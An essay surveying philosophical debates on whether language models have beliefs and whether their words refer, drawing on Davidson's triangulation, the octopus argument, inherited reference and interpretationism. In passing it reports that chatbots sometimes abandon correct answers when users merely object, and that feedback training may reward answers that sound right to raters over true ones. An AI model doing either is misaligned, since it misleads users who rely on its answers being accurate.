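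Davidson's solution is triangulation. Two people both respond to cows, and each notices the other's responses and comes to associate them with cows. The cow is a cause of both people's responses, while the nerve signals and the light entering the eyes are different for each person. Davidson takes their thoughts to be about the shared cause.

Davidson also describes a lioness stalking a gazelle. An observer will say she is responding to the gazelle, but this is partly because the gazelle is what the observer notices. If two lionesses corner it together, each watching both the gazelle and the other lioness, the observer can pick out the gazelle as what both are responding to. Davidson thinks thought requires a triangle like this, but the interaction must also include language, so the lionesses need not have beliefs. He admits that this is not a very helpful answer, because anything with language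 already has thoughts.

Ludwig objects that two observers have many causes in common. Suppose two people are watching the news and both cry out. They are responding to the picture on the screen, but the signal from the studio and the event that the cameras filmed also helped to cause both cries. Davidson proposed choosing the nearest shared cause. In *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, Ludwig (2020) discusses the problem that this might be the light just in front of the screen, which is not what the viewers are thinking about. So a second observer may help to exclude causes that affect only one person, but does not settle which shared cause the thought is about.

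Montminy (2003), in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*, doubts that it achieves even that. He imagines a Robinson Crusoe who has lived alone all his life and says "banana" when he sees one. Even after Friday arrives and they respond to bananas together, we could still take Robinson's "banana" to refer to stimulations that come from a banana, and reinterpret his other words to match, as in the case of the ducks and their shadows. Davidson did not think that such alternatives made language impossible for the rest of us, and Montminy sees no reason why they should for a solitary Robinson.

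He also questions whether Robinson must actually have met Friday. Robinson could look at a banana in exactly the same way the day before Friday arrives and the day after. Montminy argues that if interacting with Friday would show that Robinson's word referred to bananas, we can say that it already did. At most, then, a thinker must be able to triangulate, but need not ever have done so.

The philosopher Claudine Verheggen defends a version of triangulation that avoids some of these objections. According to Ludwig, she agrees that two animals responding to the same table do no more to fix the content of thoughts than one animal that looks at the table, looks away and then touches it. She thinks content is fixed when people who can already tell right from wrong answers recognise, in talking to each other, that they are responding to the same thing. Ludwig likes this as an interpretation of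 Davidson but points out that it assumes something publicly available must settle what thoughts are about. Much like Ellis, he thinks Davidson's argument for this assumption is circular.

### Surprise and the possibility of error

Davidson also used triangulation to explain how a thinker gets the idea that it could be wrong. He thought that nothing could have beliefs without this idea. In a passage from "Rational Animals" that Ludwig quotes, a man believes that he has a coin in his pocket and is surprised to find it empty. He realises that what he believed did not match the facts. The argument from surprise has four steps:

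1. Anything with beliefs must be capable of surprise.
2. To be surprised is to recognise that something one believed was false, which requires the concept of belief.
3. The concept of belief requires the idea of objective truth, that is, of how things are regardless of what anyone believes.
4. Only communication with other speakers can provide this idea.

Davidson concludes that a creature without language has no beliefs. He supported the fourth step with an analogy but did not claim to have proved it. Someone bolted to the ground could see an object's direction but could not work out its distance without looking from a second position. Similarly, he thought, another speaker provides a second point of view on the world, and without it we could not make sense of the difference between how the world seems and how it is.

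Montminy thinks the first two steps seem plausible only because "surprise" changes meaning between them. If it means being startled and changing one's view, perhaps every believer must be capable of it, but one can be startled without thinking about one's own beliefs. If it means recognising that one's belief was false, the second step is true, but there is no reason to think every believer can do this. He suggests a weaker requirement, that a believer must be disposed to adjust its view appropriately when it gets new evidence.

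The fourth step is no stronger, because a person can get a second point of view by waiting or moving. Ludwig describes someone who takes a shape on a hillside for a man, then walks closer and finds a small, withered tree. She has good reason, without anyone else's help, to conclude that her earlier belief was false. Montminy's Robinson sees every stone he throws into a pond sink, until one day the pond is frozen and a stone bounces. He can learn from this that things do not always happen as he expects.

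Young children are another difficulty for Davidson. In 1983 the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner described an experiment in which children hear a story about a boy who puts chocolate in a cupboard and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves it to another cupboard. In tests like this, most three-year-olds say that the boy will look where the chocolate is now, and most five-year-olds say that he will look where he left it. Yet three-year-olds clearly seem to have beliefs about chocolate and cupboards. If they give the wrong answer because they don't have the concept of a false belief, then having beliefs does not require that concept.

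They may give it for another reason, such as finding the question confusing. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported in 2005 that fifteen-month-old infants looked longer when a woman reached into the box that held a toy, although she had last seen the toy in another box. The infants seemed to expect her to act on her false belief. Later attempts to repeat findings of this kind have had mixed results. If infants understand false belief, they have the concept of belief when they can say hardly any words, which is a problem for the fourth step. Davidson could reply that adults have been talking to them since birth, and that a developing child has thoughts to a degree.

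These objections weaken some of Davidson's conditions more than others. Thoughts about objects, or at least the most basic ones, seem to require some causal connection with those objects. But Davidson has not shown that a thinker must have talked to anyone or must have beliefs about its own beliefs. His idea that a thinker must be able to get things wrong is still useful, because he says how this ability would show in behaviour. Someone who understands the difference between being right and agreeing with everyone else will be willing to change her mind because the new view fits further observations better, and not merely because other people disagree.

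### From chatbots to robots

Davidson's conditions apply differently to different AI systems. They concern a system's history with objects, what an interpreter can see it responding to, whether it and another speaker respond to the same object and to each other, and whether it understands that error is possible.

| System | History with objects | Visible to an interpreter | Triangulation | Grasp of error |
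|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only base model | Arguable, through text | Unmet, except for text | Unmet | Unmet by pretraining alone |
| Text-only chatbot in conversation | Arguable, through text | Unmet, except for text | Arguable for text, unmet for other objects | Arguable |
| Model that sees images | Arguable for visible things | Met for the images it receives | Arguable | Arguable |
| Agent with software tools | Arguable for files and programs | Met for files and programs | Arguable for files and programs | Arguable |
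| Robot that learns among people | Met for things it has learned to handle | Met | Arguable | Arguable |

A text-only base model meets Davidson's conditions least well. An interpreter can see exactly what text it receives but can't watch it respond to a dog, and nobody interacts with it during pretraining. Pretraining corrects its predictions to match what people wrote, even where they were wrong, so it learns to say what most people say. Davidson thought that even a teacher's corrections were not enough to give a learner the idea of error.

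Conversation gives a chatbot another speaker but usually no shared object. In Davidson's example of how people teach words, one person points and asks "What's that?", and the other answers "A cormorant". A user typing to a text-only chatbot can't point. She has to describe the bird, so she responds to the bird and the chatbot responds to her description. They can share a text, however. If they are revising a poem, both respond to its second line and to each other's remarks about it, and an onlooker can see that they do. If triangulation gives thoughts their objects, a text-only chatbot is more likely to have thoughts about words than about birds. It may also be able to have thoughts about its user, since Davidson counts writing to people among the ways of getting to know them.

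It is less clear whether a chatbot grasps that it could be wrong. Chatbots readily apologise for mistakes, but they sometimes give up a correct answer just because the user objects. By Davidson's standard, this is evidence that they don't grasp that they could be wrong. But in the same conversation, a chatbot may also change an answer because the user supplies good evidence, which is evidence that it does.

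A model that accepts images can take part in an exchange much like the one about the cormorant. The user photographs the bird, asks what it is and gets the right answer. If she is looking at the bird, the nearest cause that she and the model share is the bird, because light from it reached her eyes and the camera separately. If she is looking at the photograph on her screen, the nearest shared cause is the photograph. She might be thinking about the bird in both cases, so Ludwig's objection about television applies too.

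Developers often train such models on pictures with captions. The bird helped cause the picture, and the caption records how another observer responded to the bird, so the training data contain two sides of a triangle. The third side is missing because the caption's writer never sees what the model does. If people later look at a picture, rate the model's answer and train the model on their ratings, they supply a version of that side. This exchange is much more limited than one between a parent and a child, but Davidson doesn't say how rich it has to be. Given what he says about sense organs, having a camera instead of an eye should not count against the model.

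For an agent with software tools, the shared objects may be files and programs. The agent changes a program, runs a test that fails, and changes the program again, while the user watches the same test and comments on the changes. Both respond to the program and to each other, and the agent revises its work because the test failed, not because the user disagreed. This comes closer to meeting Davidson's conditions than a conversation about dogs does, though it gives the agent no new contact with dogs. Some tools also let an agent respond to physical conditions, such as the temperature of a room when it can read a thermometer.

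Davidson designed his revised test for objects like a robot that works alongside people. The interrogator can hand it a cup, hide the cup and see what it does. But the robot's history still matters. Developers often train robots in computer simulations, and a robot that had learned "cup" only there would be like the man who had met only cogs. On Davidson's reasoning, its word would apply to simulated cups, and it would be mistaken when it first called a real cup a "cup". It could acquire a history with real cups by learning from them. If its weights stay fixed once it is in use, however, what it learns may last only as long as its record of recent events.

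### Whether training on human text is a history

For a text-only model, the case depends on whether training counts as a history with the things the text describes. Some of Davidson's remarks suggest that it could. He requires only that a thought about squid trace back "somehow" to squid, and people who had seen squid wrote some of the text a model learns from. The man who had met only cogs had neither seen dogs nor heard about them, which suggests that hearing about dogs might have made a difference.

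Davidson's remarks about computers point the other way. He accepts that someone's knowledge of dogs must be part of the history of a machine that prints "That's a dog", but says this may not be enough for the machine to know or mean anything about dogs. In his example, a programmer understood the words but gave the machine only the connections between them. A language model instead found the connections in what millions of people wrote. But if the connections are only between words, it should make no difference whether they came from one programmer or millions of writers.

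Davidson said that an artificial object can have thoughts only if it has learned from causal interactions with the world. A language model learns from text. Text is part of the world, and training is a causal interaction with it, so the model has a history with text. People also learn about many things only from text. Someone who has never seen a squid can form beliefs about squid by reading about them. But she understands what she reads by using what she already knows from experience about animals, water and arms. A text-only model would have to acquire all its concepts from text, including the ones it needed to understand the rest.

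## Whether text alone can supply concepts

The linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that no system could learn what words mean from text alone. They define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, written as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is something a speaker could use *e* to communicate. On this account, understanding someone means working out *i* from *e*. A model in pretraining receives many examples of *e* and none of *i*, so they conclude that it cannot learn which *i* goes with which *e*.

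### The octopus

Bender and Koller's best-known illustration involves two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the cable between them. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to anything A is likely to send. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

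The octopus handles small talk well. One day A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks what B thinks of it. The octopus doesn't know what a rope or a coconut is, but it has noticed that B often answered similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", and A may well accept this reply. Later a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. The octopus doesn't understand what she is asking for and can't help her.

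The story supports a claim about meaning and a prediction about behaviour. The prediction is that a system trained on form will eventually give a reply that shows it doesn't understand. When Bender and Koller sent the message about the bear to GPT-2, an early language model, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Chatbots now give sensible advice about bears and sticks. They learn from far more text than the octopus, which had only two people's conversations, but Bender and Koller say that the quantity makes no difference. People always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise an endless list of replies. This argument assumes that a system without meaning can only memorise. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, points out that models are too small to store most of their training text, so they need some other way of working out the missing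 word.

The claim about meaning could be true even if the octopus had saved A's life. Bender and Koller illustrate this with two further cases. In one, developers train a model on all the Java programs shared online, without showing it what any program does, and then ask it to run one. In the other, they train a model on English text and many photographs, with nothing linking the text to the photographs, and ask how many dogs in a photograph are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that these tests would be unfair, because the training data leave out what the tests require. They think a language model's training text likewise leaves out the connection between language and the world.

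Colleagues objected that shared code often includes unit tests, which state what a program should produce from a given input. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn some of Java's meaning from these, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. That may not be necessary, because a model that got better at predicting unit tests by working out what the programs do would have found the connection for itself. But a program's output, unlike a coconut, can be written down in full, so this case does not show how a model could learn from text what "coconut" refers to.

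"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) also cites research showing that children learn words mainly by attending to things together with other people. For instance, Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. This research is good evidence about how children learn, but much weaker evidence about what a very different learner could do with trillions of words.

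The best reply to the octopus argument is that text is an effect of people's thoughts, and a learner can often work out a hidden cause from its effects. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They also describe AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Some proteins fold around a zinc ion, and AlphaFold often arranges these correctly around the place where the ion would be, even though its data included no zinc ions. What people write about coconuts depends on what they believe about coconuts, which depends on what coconuts are like, so a model could learn a lot from text about how coconuts are related to palms, shells and milk. But AlphaFold's success is not enough to show that it has the concept ZINC, and a model that had learned these relations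 might likewise not be thinking of coconuts.

### Conceptual role without reference

Piantadosi and Hill think that the octopus has part of the meaning of "coconut" but lacks another part, such as what coconuts look like. They accuse Bender and Koller of assuming that a word's meaning depends on what it refers to. The phrase "aphid-sized accordion" means something although there are no such accordions. The meaning of "postage stamp" also seems to depend little on the stamps anyone has seen. A country could make its stamps out of clear glass or larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use scents as stamps. We would recognise all of these as stamps because of their role. Someone pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered.

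Similarly, most people who have learned that force equals mass times acceleration, *f* = *ma*, can't say what forces or masses ultimately are. They understand each term largely through its relation to the other two. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that conceptual role supplies much of meaning and that reference is an optional part of it, important for some concepts and not others. Once a model assigns a high probability to people attaching stamps to letters to have them delivered, it has acquired some of the conceptual role of POSTAGE STAMP. Piantadosi and Hill expect cameras and other sensors to enrich models' concepts. They don't claim that these concepts are exactly the same as ours, so they need only similar roles in models and people, which weakens the instability objection without answering it.

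A conceptual role is a pattern of transitions among thoughts, whereas a text-only model learns from patterns among words. These patterns can differ. People often write that the moon is made of cheese, but hardly any of them believe it. A model that predicts text well should therefore give "cheese" a fairly high probability after "The moon is made of", and this probability is not a degree of belief. Davidson's interpreter could begin with the sentences a speaker holds true, but it is hard to say which sentences, if any, a base model holds true, because it has learned to continue text by astronomers, novelists and liars alike. The statistical relations it has learned could be as extensive as any person's web of beliefs without including any beliefs.

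On the other hand, a model can predict all these writers more easily if it keeps track of the differences between them. If it continues a nursery story about the moon with "cheese" and a geology textbook's account of the moon with "rock", it has learned more than that "moon" and "cheese" go together. It might have one body of information about the moon that it uses differently for different writers, or it might just have separate habits for stories and textbooks. Only the first would be much like a web of beliefs. Piantadosi and Hill agree that training data and training objectives can't settle such questions, because conceptual roles are relations among a model's internal states. The text a model produces is fairly indirect evidence about those roles.

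Inferentialists such as Robert Brandom say that a word's meaning lies in the inferences it licenses, whether or not people actually make them. Someone who says there is an oak in the garden is committed to there being a tree there, and others can hold her to this even if it had never crossed her mind. On this view, a speaker needs the right habits with words and must also be answerable to the rules for using them. Sambrotta (2023), in *If God Looked Into AIs, Would He Be Able To See There*, asks whether a chatbot can be a genuine user of language if no one holds it responsible for what it produces. Users do challenge chatbots, which often withdraw a claim and sometimes defend it with reasons, but people blame the developer when bad advice does harm. A chatbot might be capable of commitment if that only requires treating a good objection as a reason to change one's mind, but present chatbots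 probably do not qualify if it requires having something to lose.

Even if a model's states had exactly the same roles as a person's, Hilary Putnam's example of Twin Earth suggests that they could differ in content. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a substance called XYZ instead of H₂O. Its inhabitants, who know no chemistry, reason about what they call "water" exactly as we did before we knew any, but their word refers to XYZ and ours refers to H₂O. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, conclude that inferences are not enough to fix what a word refers to. In the 1980s, Ned Block defended a similar view, in which a concept's meaning depends on both its role inside the head and its relation to the world.

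Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's "and" means nothing unless the sentences it joins already have content, even if the model's text always follows the rules for the word. Under those rules, someone who accepts two claims may join them with "and", and someone who accepts the joint claim may infer either part. Since "and" does not refer to anything, this role might seem enough to give it meaning. They answer that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern. An AND-gate has a high voltage at its output exactly when both of its inputs do, but it does not express the concept AND, because voltages are not claims and so are neither true nor false.

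A language model's states are related in far more complicated ways than the voltages in a circuit. As with Dennett's thermostat, adding connections reduces the number of things the states could plausibly be about, but never to one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a language, English*, with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its speakers produced text with the same statistics as ours, a model trained on that text would end up with the same weights.

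English* is harder to imagine than it may seem. Swapping the meanings of "rain" and "sunshine", for example, would change what people write about umbrellas. The statistics would all stay the same only if the new meanings differed from ours very systematically, as when the interpreter at the pond took "dar" to refer to the shadows of ducks. Such reinterpretation is as much a problem for people as for models. If something about our history or surroundings determines that we are talking about ducks, it might determine the same for a model.

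### Inheriting reference from other speakers

History distinguishes "water" on Earth from "water" on Twin Earth, because our word comes from people who dealt with H₂O. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words have histories too. In their example, Luke has read just one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though his only substantial belief about "Peano" fits Gödel. He refers to Peano because he got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. Ant tracks that happened to have the same shape as Luke's sentence would not refer to anyone, because they have no such history.

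People often rely on one another in this way. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he used it for whatever the experts call elms. A model trained on the sentence Luke read gets the name "Peano" from the same source he did. Its input no longer looks like mere form once we consider where the words came from.

Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers, and that its lack of experience doesn't rule out reference. They don't claim to have proved that models' words do refer. They imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the world only through text on a screen that responds to his brain. If he learned to send messages such as "Get me out of here!", most people would count him as one of us and take his "Peano" to refer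 to Peano. This is plausible, but Izzy has a human brain and presumably wants to get out. These are reasons to think he means something by his words, and we don't have them in the case of a model.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that speakers can refer to things they know almost nothing about, but argue that they must have the right intentions. A woman called Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes that she means one. Most people would still judge her statement false. If so, her intention settled which meaning "bat" had, even though her hearers had good reason to choose the other. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think this applies to all words, because any string of letters could have meant anything, and a speaker's attitudes connect her with one set of conventions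 rather than another. The intention need not be conscious. Sita has it if a thought containing her concept of the animal explains why she says "bat".

They give several reasons for denying that models have such intentions. A model receives text as numbered tokens, which need not match units of meaning, and the number for "bat" is the same whichever kind of bat the writer meant. A network of the same design could process protein sequences or the brain activity of a fish, and they doubt that anything inside it marks its input as language. Finally, since training rewards only the prediction of tokens, any implicit beliefs a model has would be about tokens. So if a chatbot mentions bats in reply to a question about flying mammals, they say its word "bat" refers to neither the animal nor the sports equipment. Readers pretend that someone meant the animal, and usually learn something true that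 way.

The point about numbers applies only to the start of the computation, before attention has brought in the context. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) gives the example of "play", which has one vector in "the children play" and another in "theatrical play". A model can therefore treat the two kinds of bat differently. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that it is only distinguishing two patterns of words. But on their own account, an implicit intention requires only an internal state that represents bats and leads the system to produce "bat". General facts about tokens and training don't rule out such states, so finding out whether a network has them requires examining its internal activity.

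In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), Koch assumes, as most researchers do, that models have no mental states like ours. He argues that the names they produce refer anyway, because training passes on the reference that the names had in the data. Hattiangadi and Schoubye rely here on Saul Kripke, who wrote that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it as the previous speaker did. If a man hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark, he is no longer referring to the emperor. This example shows that a new intention can break a chain of use, but not that continuing the chain requires an intention. A model that writes "Napoleon" in an essay on Waterloo is not giving the name to something else.

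Koch extends his argument from names to words for kinds of thing. Green (2025) considers this strategy needlessly controversial in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, and Koch (2025) defends it in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* The paper *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's names belong to the chains of communication that link human speakers, but allows that the model's outputs can be meaningful and true for another reason.

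In *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Jessica Pepp offers a way to settle part of the dispute. She distinguishes the meaning words have as part of a language from the meaning they get from the beliefs and intentions of whoever produces them. Human speech has both kinds, and a model's text has only the first. This seems right as an account of words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye may be correct that no one meant anything by the chatbot's sentence about bats, but it is still an English sentence, and the question before it makes clear which sense of "bat" is relevant.

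A word can refer to something even if whatever produced it lacks the concept. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* contains the word "pesticide", which refers to pesticides, but the photocopier doesn't have the concept PESTICIDE. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald 2024) considers whether a model's new text could have derived meaning in the same way, though names that a model has made up are harder to explain like this. Mandelkern and Linzen say explicitly that they are asking whether a model's words refer, not whether the model itself does.

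Søgaard describes two models trained on the same text from different random starting weights. Both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", but one has connected doors with slamming and the other has connected them only with Benny. If a word's history is enough to fix what it refers to, "door" refers to doors in both models, because the word has the same history in each. It would also refer to doors in a model that had learned nothing from the text except to put a capital letter after a full stop. Someone who knows very little about Peano can still infer that he was a person, wonder when he died and later find out that he did not prove a theorem credited to him. That person has something they can use in new thoughts, and the history of the name settles whom those thoughts are about. A word's history does not give a model an internal state with a similar role, though if the model had one, history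 might settle what it was about.

### What a model's states are for

The philosopher Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that a state's content depends on its function in the system. The frog's neural state was about flies because its function was to respond to flies. A model that only continues text succeeds when it produces the words a person would have written. Butlin says this requires information about words, so the model's states are about words. But a chatbot that gives medical advice succeeds only if the patient has the illness it diagnoses. It needs information about rashes and fevers, and its states could be about them, although it learns of them only from what patients type. It could also rely on human speakers to settle exactly what its concepts apply to, as Putnam did with elms.

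Butlin's argument draws attention to what would count as a mistake by the model, which inherited reference leaves out. But his contrast between the two systems is too sharp. The frog's state helped its ancestors survive by detecting flies, which is why we say it is about flies and not about survival. Likewise, training rewards a model for good predictions, but a state in the model might help it predict a doctor's notes because that state matches the patient's illness. Pretraining can supply this sort of function only where writers are mostly right. If nearly everyone who writes about a disease has the same false belief about it, a state that matches the belief will predict their words better than one that matches the disease.

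Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that later training can make up for this. When people rate a chatbot's answers for accuracy, the training strengthens whatever leads to true answers, and this may give the model's states the function of tracking facts. But if the raters reward answers that merely sound right to them, the states will have the function of producing agreeable answers. The risk is smaller where a computer can check the result, for instance by running a program the model wrote, but most of what can be checked this way concerns numbers and programs.

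Schüle doubts that later training makes much difference to what a model's words mean. He says that it mainly controls the output and leaves the internal representations largely as they were, and that pretraining alone had already produced similar abilities in earlier models. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept these points, because a model's states could come from pretraining and acquire the function of tracking facts later. Feathers, similarly, probably kept animals warm before they helped with flight, and acquired that new function when natural selection began to favour them for it.

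Søgaard's objection is more troublesome. Suppose a base model already converses so well that training on human feedback changes none of its weights. The trained and untrained networks are then identical, but on the view that only chatbots refer, the trained one understands language and the other doesn't. If people shared copies of both online, no one could tell by examining a copy whether it understood anything. Søgaard finds this absurd. Davidson would not, since he accepted that Swampman had no thoughts although he was physically identical to a man who did. Theories that give weight to history always have consequences of this kind, but here the difference in history is very slight, and it is hard to believe that a network could acquire concepts through training that didn't change it.

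Søgaard sorts the main positions by whether they allow a model's words to have inferential meaning, which comes from relations to other words, and whether they allow those words to refer to things.

| Position | Inferential meaning | Reference | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form only | No | No | Bender and Koller |
| Inference only | Yes | No | Piantadosi and Hill |
| Structure | Yes | Yes, because the model's internal structure matches that of the world | Søgaard in earlier work |
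| Shared history | Yes | Yes, because the words come from a community that uses them to refer | Mandelkern and Linzen, Koch |
| Chatbots only | Yes | Only after training on human feedback | Butlin, Coelho Mollo and Millière |
| Structure and history | Yes | Yes, for both reasons | Søgaard |

He suspects that people who hold the first position would accept the second if pressed, because models draw correct inferences about sentences new to them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would not, since they hold that even a model's "and" means nothing. Everyone from the third row down thinks that some models' words refer, but they disagree about why. Søgaard suggests that different words may refer for different reasons. A name such as "Peano" depends mainly on its history, whereas "red" may depend more on whether a model's colour words are related to one another as the colours are. The evidence about such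 structure comes from studies of networks' internal activity.

### What text leaves out

Some of what people know about coconuts, such as how heavy one feels in the hand, rarely gets written down. Qihui Xu and colleagues measured the effect of such gaps in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025). They used two existing sets of human ratings of thousands of words. In one, 829 people had rated words on features such as how pleasant, exciting and concrete their meanings were. In the other, about 3,500 people had rated how much they experienced what a word stands for through each sense, including taste, smell and touch, and through actions of different body parts, such as the hand and foot.

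The researchers asked language models to rate the same words on the same scales and compared the results for 4,442 of them. The models agreed with people most on features that involve neither the senses nor movement, less on sensory features, and least on actions of the body. Models whose training had included images came closer to people on features connected with sight. This fits earlier studies, cited by Piantadosi and Hill, in which models trained on more than text matched human judgements better than text-only models did. But models trained on images usually also differ from the others in size and other aspects of training, so images may not explain all of the improvement.

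These results are good evidence that the models had not recovered everything in people's concepts from text. But the models date from 2022 and 2023, and newer ones may do better, so the results don't show that the missing information can't be learned from text. They also don't show that the models lacked the concepts. The scales cover human experience, and a model could misjudge how much people use their hands with coconuts and still be right that coconuts are hard-shelled fruits that grow on palms.

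## Whether a language model can be interpreted as a believer

An interpretationist can judge whether a language model has beliefs from what it does and what it would do in other circumstances, without first settling what it could learn about the world from text. Davidson's interpreter would apply the principle of charity to a chatbot's sentences, and Dennett's would test whether treating the chatbot as a rational believer predicted what it did next.

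### Names for new things

A rival explanation is that chatbots are more like libraries than people. The psychologist Alison Gopnik calls language models a "cultural technology" that passes on what people have written but has no ideas of its own. Lederman and Mahowald name this view bibliotechnism and begin by defending it. They distinguish basic meaning, which words get directly from someone with beliefs, desires and intentions, from derivative meaning, which the words on a photocopy inherit from the original.

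Unlike photocopiers, language models constantly write new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald think that new sentences can have derivative meaning too. They imagine a program that replaces each name in a sentence with another from its data, and so turns "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The new sentence is false but meaningful, because its words inherit their meanings and its structure comes from the original. A program that chose words at random might print the same sentence by chance, but its output as a whole would mean nothing. Language models differ from the random program because they produce intelligible text as a result of learning from intelligible text, and would presumably produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

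Names that a model makes up are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and give true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but probably nobody had used it for him before, in which case it can't have inherited its reference from the training text. They also propose asking a model to draw a new picture out of typed characters, name its parts and describe it using those names, so that even the things named would be new. They don't measure how reliably models can do either task, and consider only what would follow if models can.

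They consider whether the name could get its reference from some person's intentions instead:

- The people who rated the model's answers in training might supply the intention. But a model without this training could probably invent names just as well.
- The developers might have intended the model's words to refer. But if two teams built the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure how probable sentences are, it would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred.
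- The user might intend the name to refer to whoever the description fits. But if a random process had happened to produce the same request, the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
- A reader might give the name its reference by understanding it. They find this the most promising answer, but a reader can also understand a sentence written by the wind.

Saying that the model intended "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre is simpler, and it also predicts how the model would answer further questions about Starlight. Interpretationists require both simplicity and accurate predictions. "She wanted coffee" explains why someone bought a cup far more simply than an account of her cells would. We gain nothing by saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground, since gravity explains the fall just as simply and predicts more.

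Lederman and Mahowald conclude only that anyone who gives interpretationism some chance of being true should become more confident that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. Suppose a person is 40 per cent confident in interpretationism, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that models have beliefs if it is false. If it is true, she thinks the chance is 50 per cent before she learns about the invented names and 90 per cent afterwards. Her overall confidence then rises from 26 to 42 per cent:

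0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42

A model could also produce the story of Marion Starlight without having chosen anyone at the start. In 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues described a similar possibility in the game of twenty questions, where a chatbot says that it has thought of an object and the user tries to guess it. If the user has the chatbot regenerate its final answer, it may name a different object that also fits everything it has said, which suggests that it never settled on one. An investigator could test for this with Marion Starlight by stopping the model after its first sentence and asking many times who she is. If it gave several different answers, it would not yet have intended the name to refer to Robespierre. A model that writes out intermediate steps before answering could record its choice there, which would make it more likely to pass the test.

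### From answering questions to having a mind

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, use a kind of holism to argue that chatbots have minds. They start from what they consider a simple observation, that ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. For example, it can say what the capital of France is, and if a user tells it that it has named the wrong author for a book, it acknowledges the mistake and corrects itself. They then rely on a series of links between abilities and mental states:

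| If a system… | then it also… |
|---|---|
| understands questions in English | knows what English words mean and how they combine |
| reliably gives correct answers on a topic | knows things about that topic |
| knows something | believes it |
| answers questions | performs actions |
| performs actions | has intentions |
| has intentions | has the goal of carrying them out |
| chooses actions to reach goals and answers to fit questions | can reason |

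They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, with knowledge, beliefs, desires and plans.

These links connect answering with knowing and acting with intending, whereas Davidson's holism connected beliefs with other beliefs, such as a belief about a gun with beliefs about triggers. The claim is only that answering is strong evidence of belief, as opening a safe is strong evidence of knowing the combination, and not that having beliefs is part of what it is to answer questions. An atomist who thinks that a creature could in principle have just one mental state can accept this, since we are unlikely ever to meet such a creature. Someone who agrees that Anthropic's chatbot Claude has told him the capital of Spain, but denies that it knows the answer, has to explain why he uses tests to find out what students know.

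A critic could accept all the links and reason in the opposite direction. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it does not perform actions, so it does not really answer questions. Cappelen and Dever recognise this possibility. Davidson himself reasoned this way about the timetable computer, which did not know when the flight left because it did not know what a flight was. Holism is compatible with both arguments, so we have to decide whether we are more confident that ChatGPT answers questions or that it lacks something answering requires.

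Reasoning backwards is less reliable if the links have exceptions. Suppose 100 systems answer questions and 95 of them have beliefs. Answering is very good evidence of belief. But if only ten systems in total lack beliefs, half of them answer questions, so knowing that a system lacks beliefs is little help in predicting whether it answers questions.

The critic also has to show that a whole kind of state is missing, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye tried to do for the intention to refer to bats. One strange answer does not show that the whole network is missing. Cappelen and Dever think it is a fallacy to infer from poor performance that a system has no mind. Children make things up and adults misremember, but both have beliefs. Aliens with perfect recall would be wrong to conclude that people have no minds because people can't say everything that happened 742 days ago.

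Cappelen and Dever defend their starting point by arguing that people are extremely good at recognising minds, with a success rate they put well above 99 per cent. People rarely think that refrigerators have beliefs or that their neighbours have none. ELIZA, a 1960s program that used simple rules to produce canned replies, fooled people only briefly, if at all. People have now had much longer conversations with chatbots and still describe them as understanding and answering.

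DeVita's *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* gives a reason to doubt that this success extends to chatbots. People probably evolved the ability to read minds by interacting with other people, and it may misfire when a machine produces similar language. This seems right. A cashier who has never accepted a forged banknote may have seen only clumsy forgeries. Similarly, a good record of reading human minds may not carry over to chatbots, because training on human text makes them sound like people whether or not they have minds.

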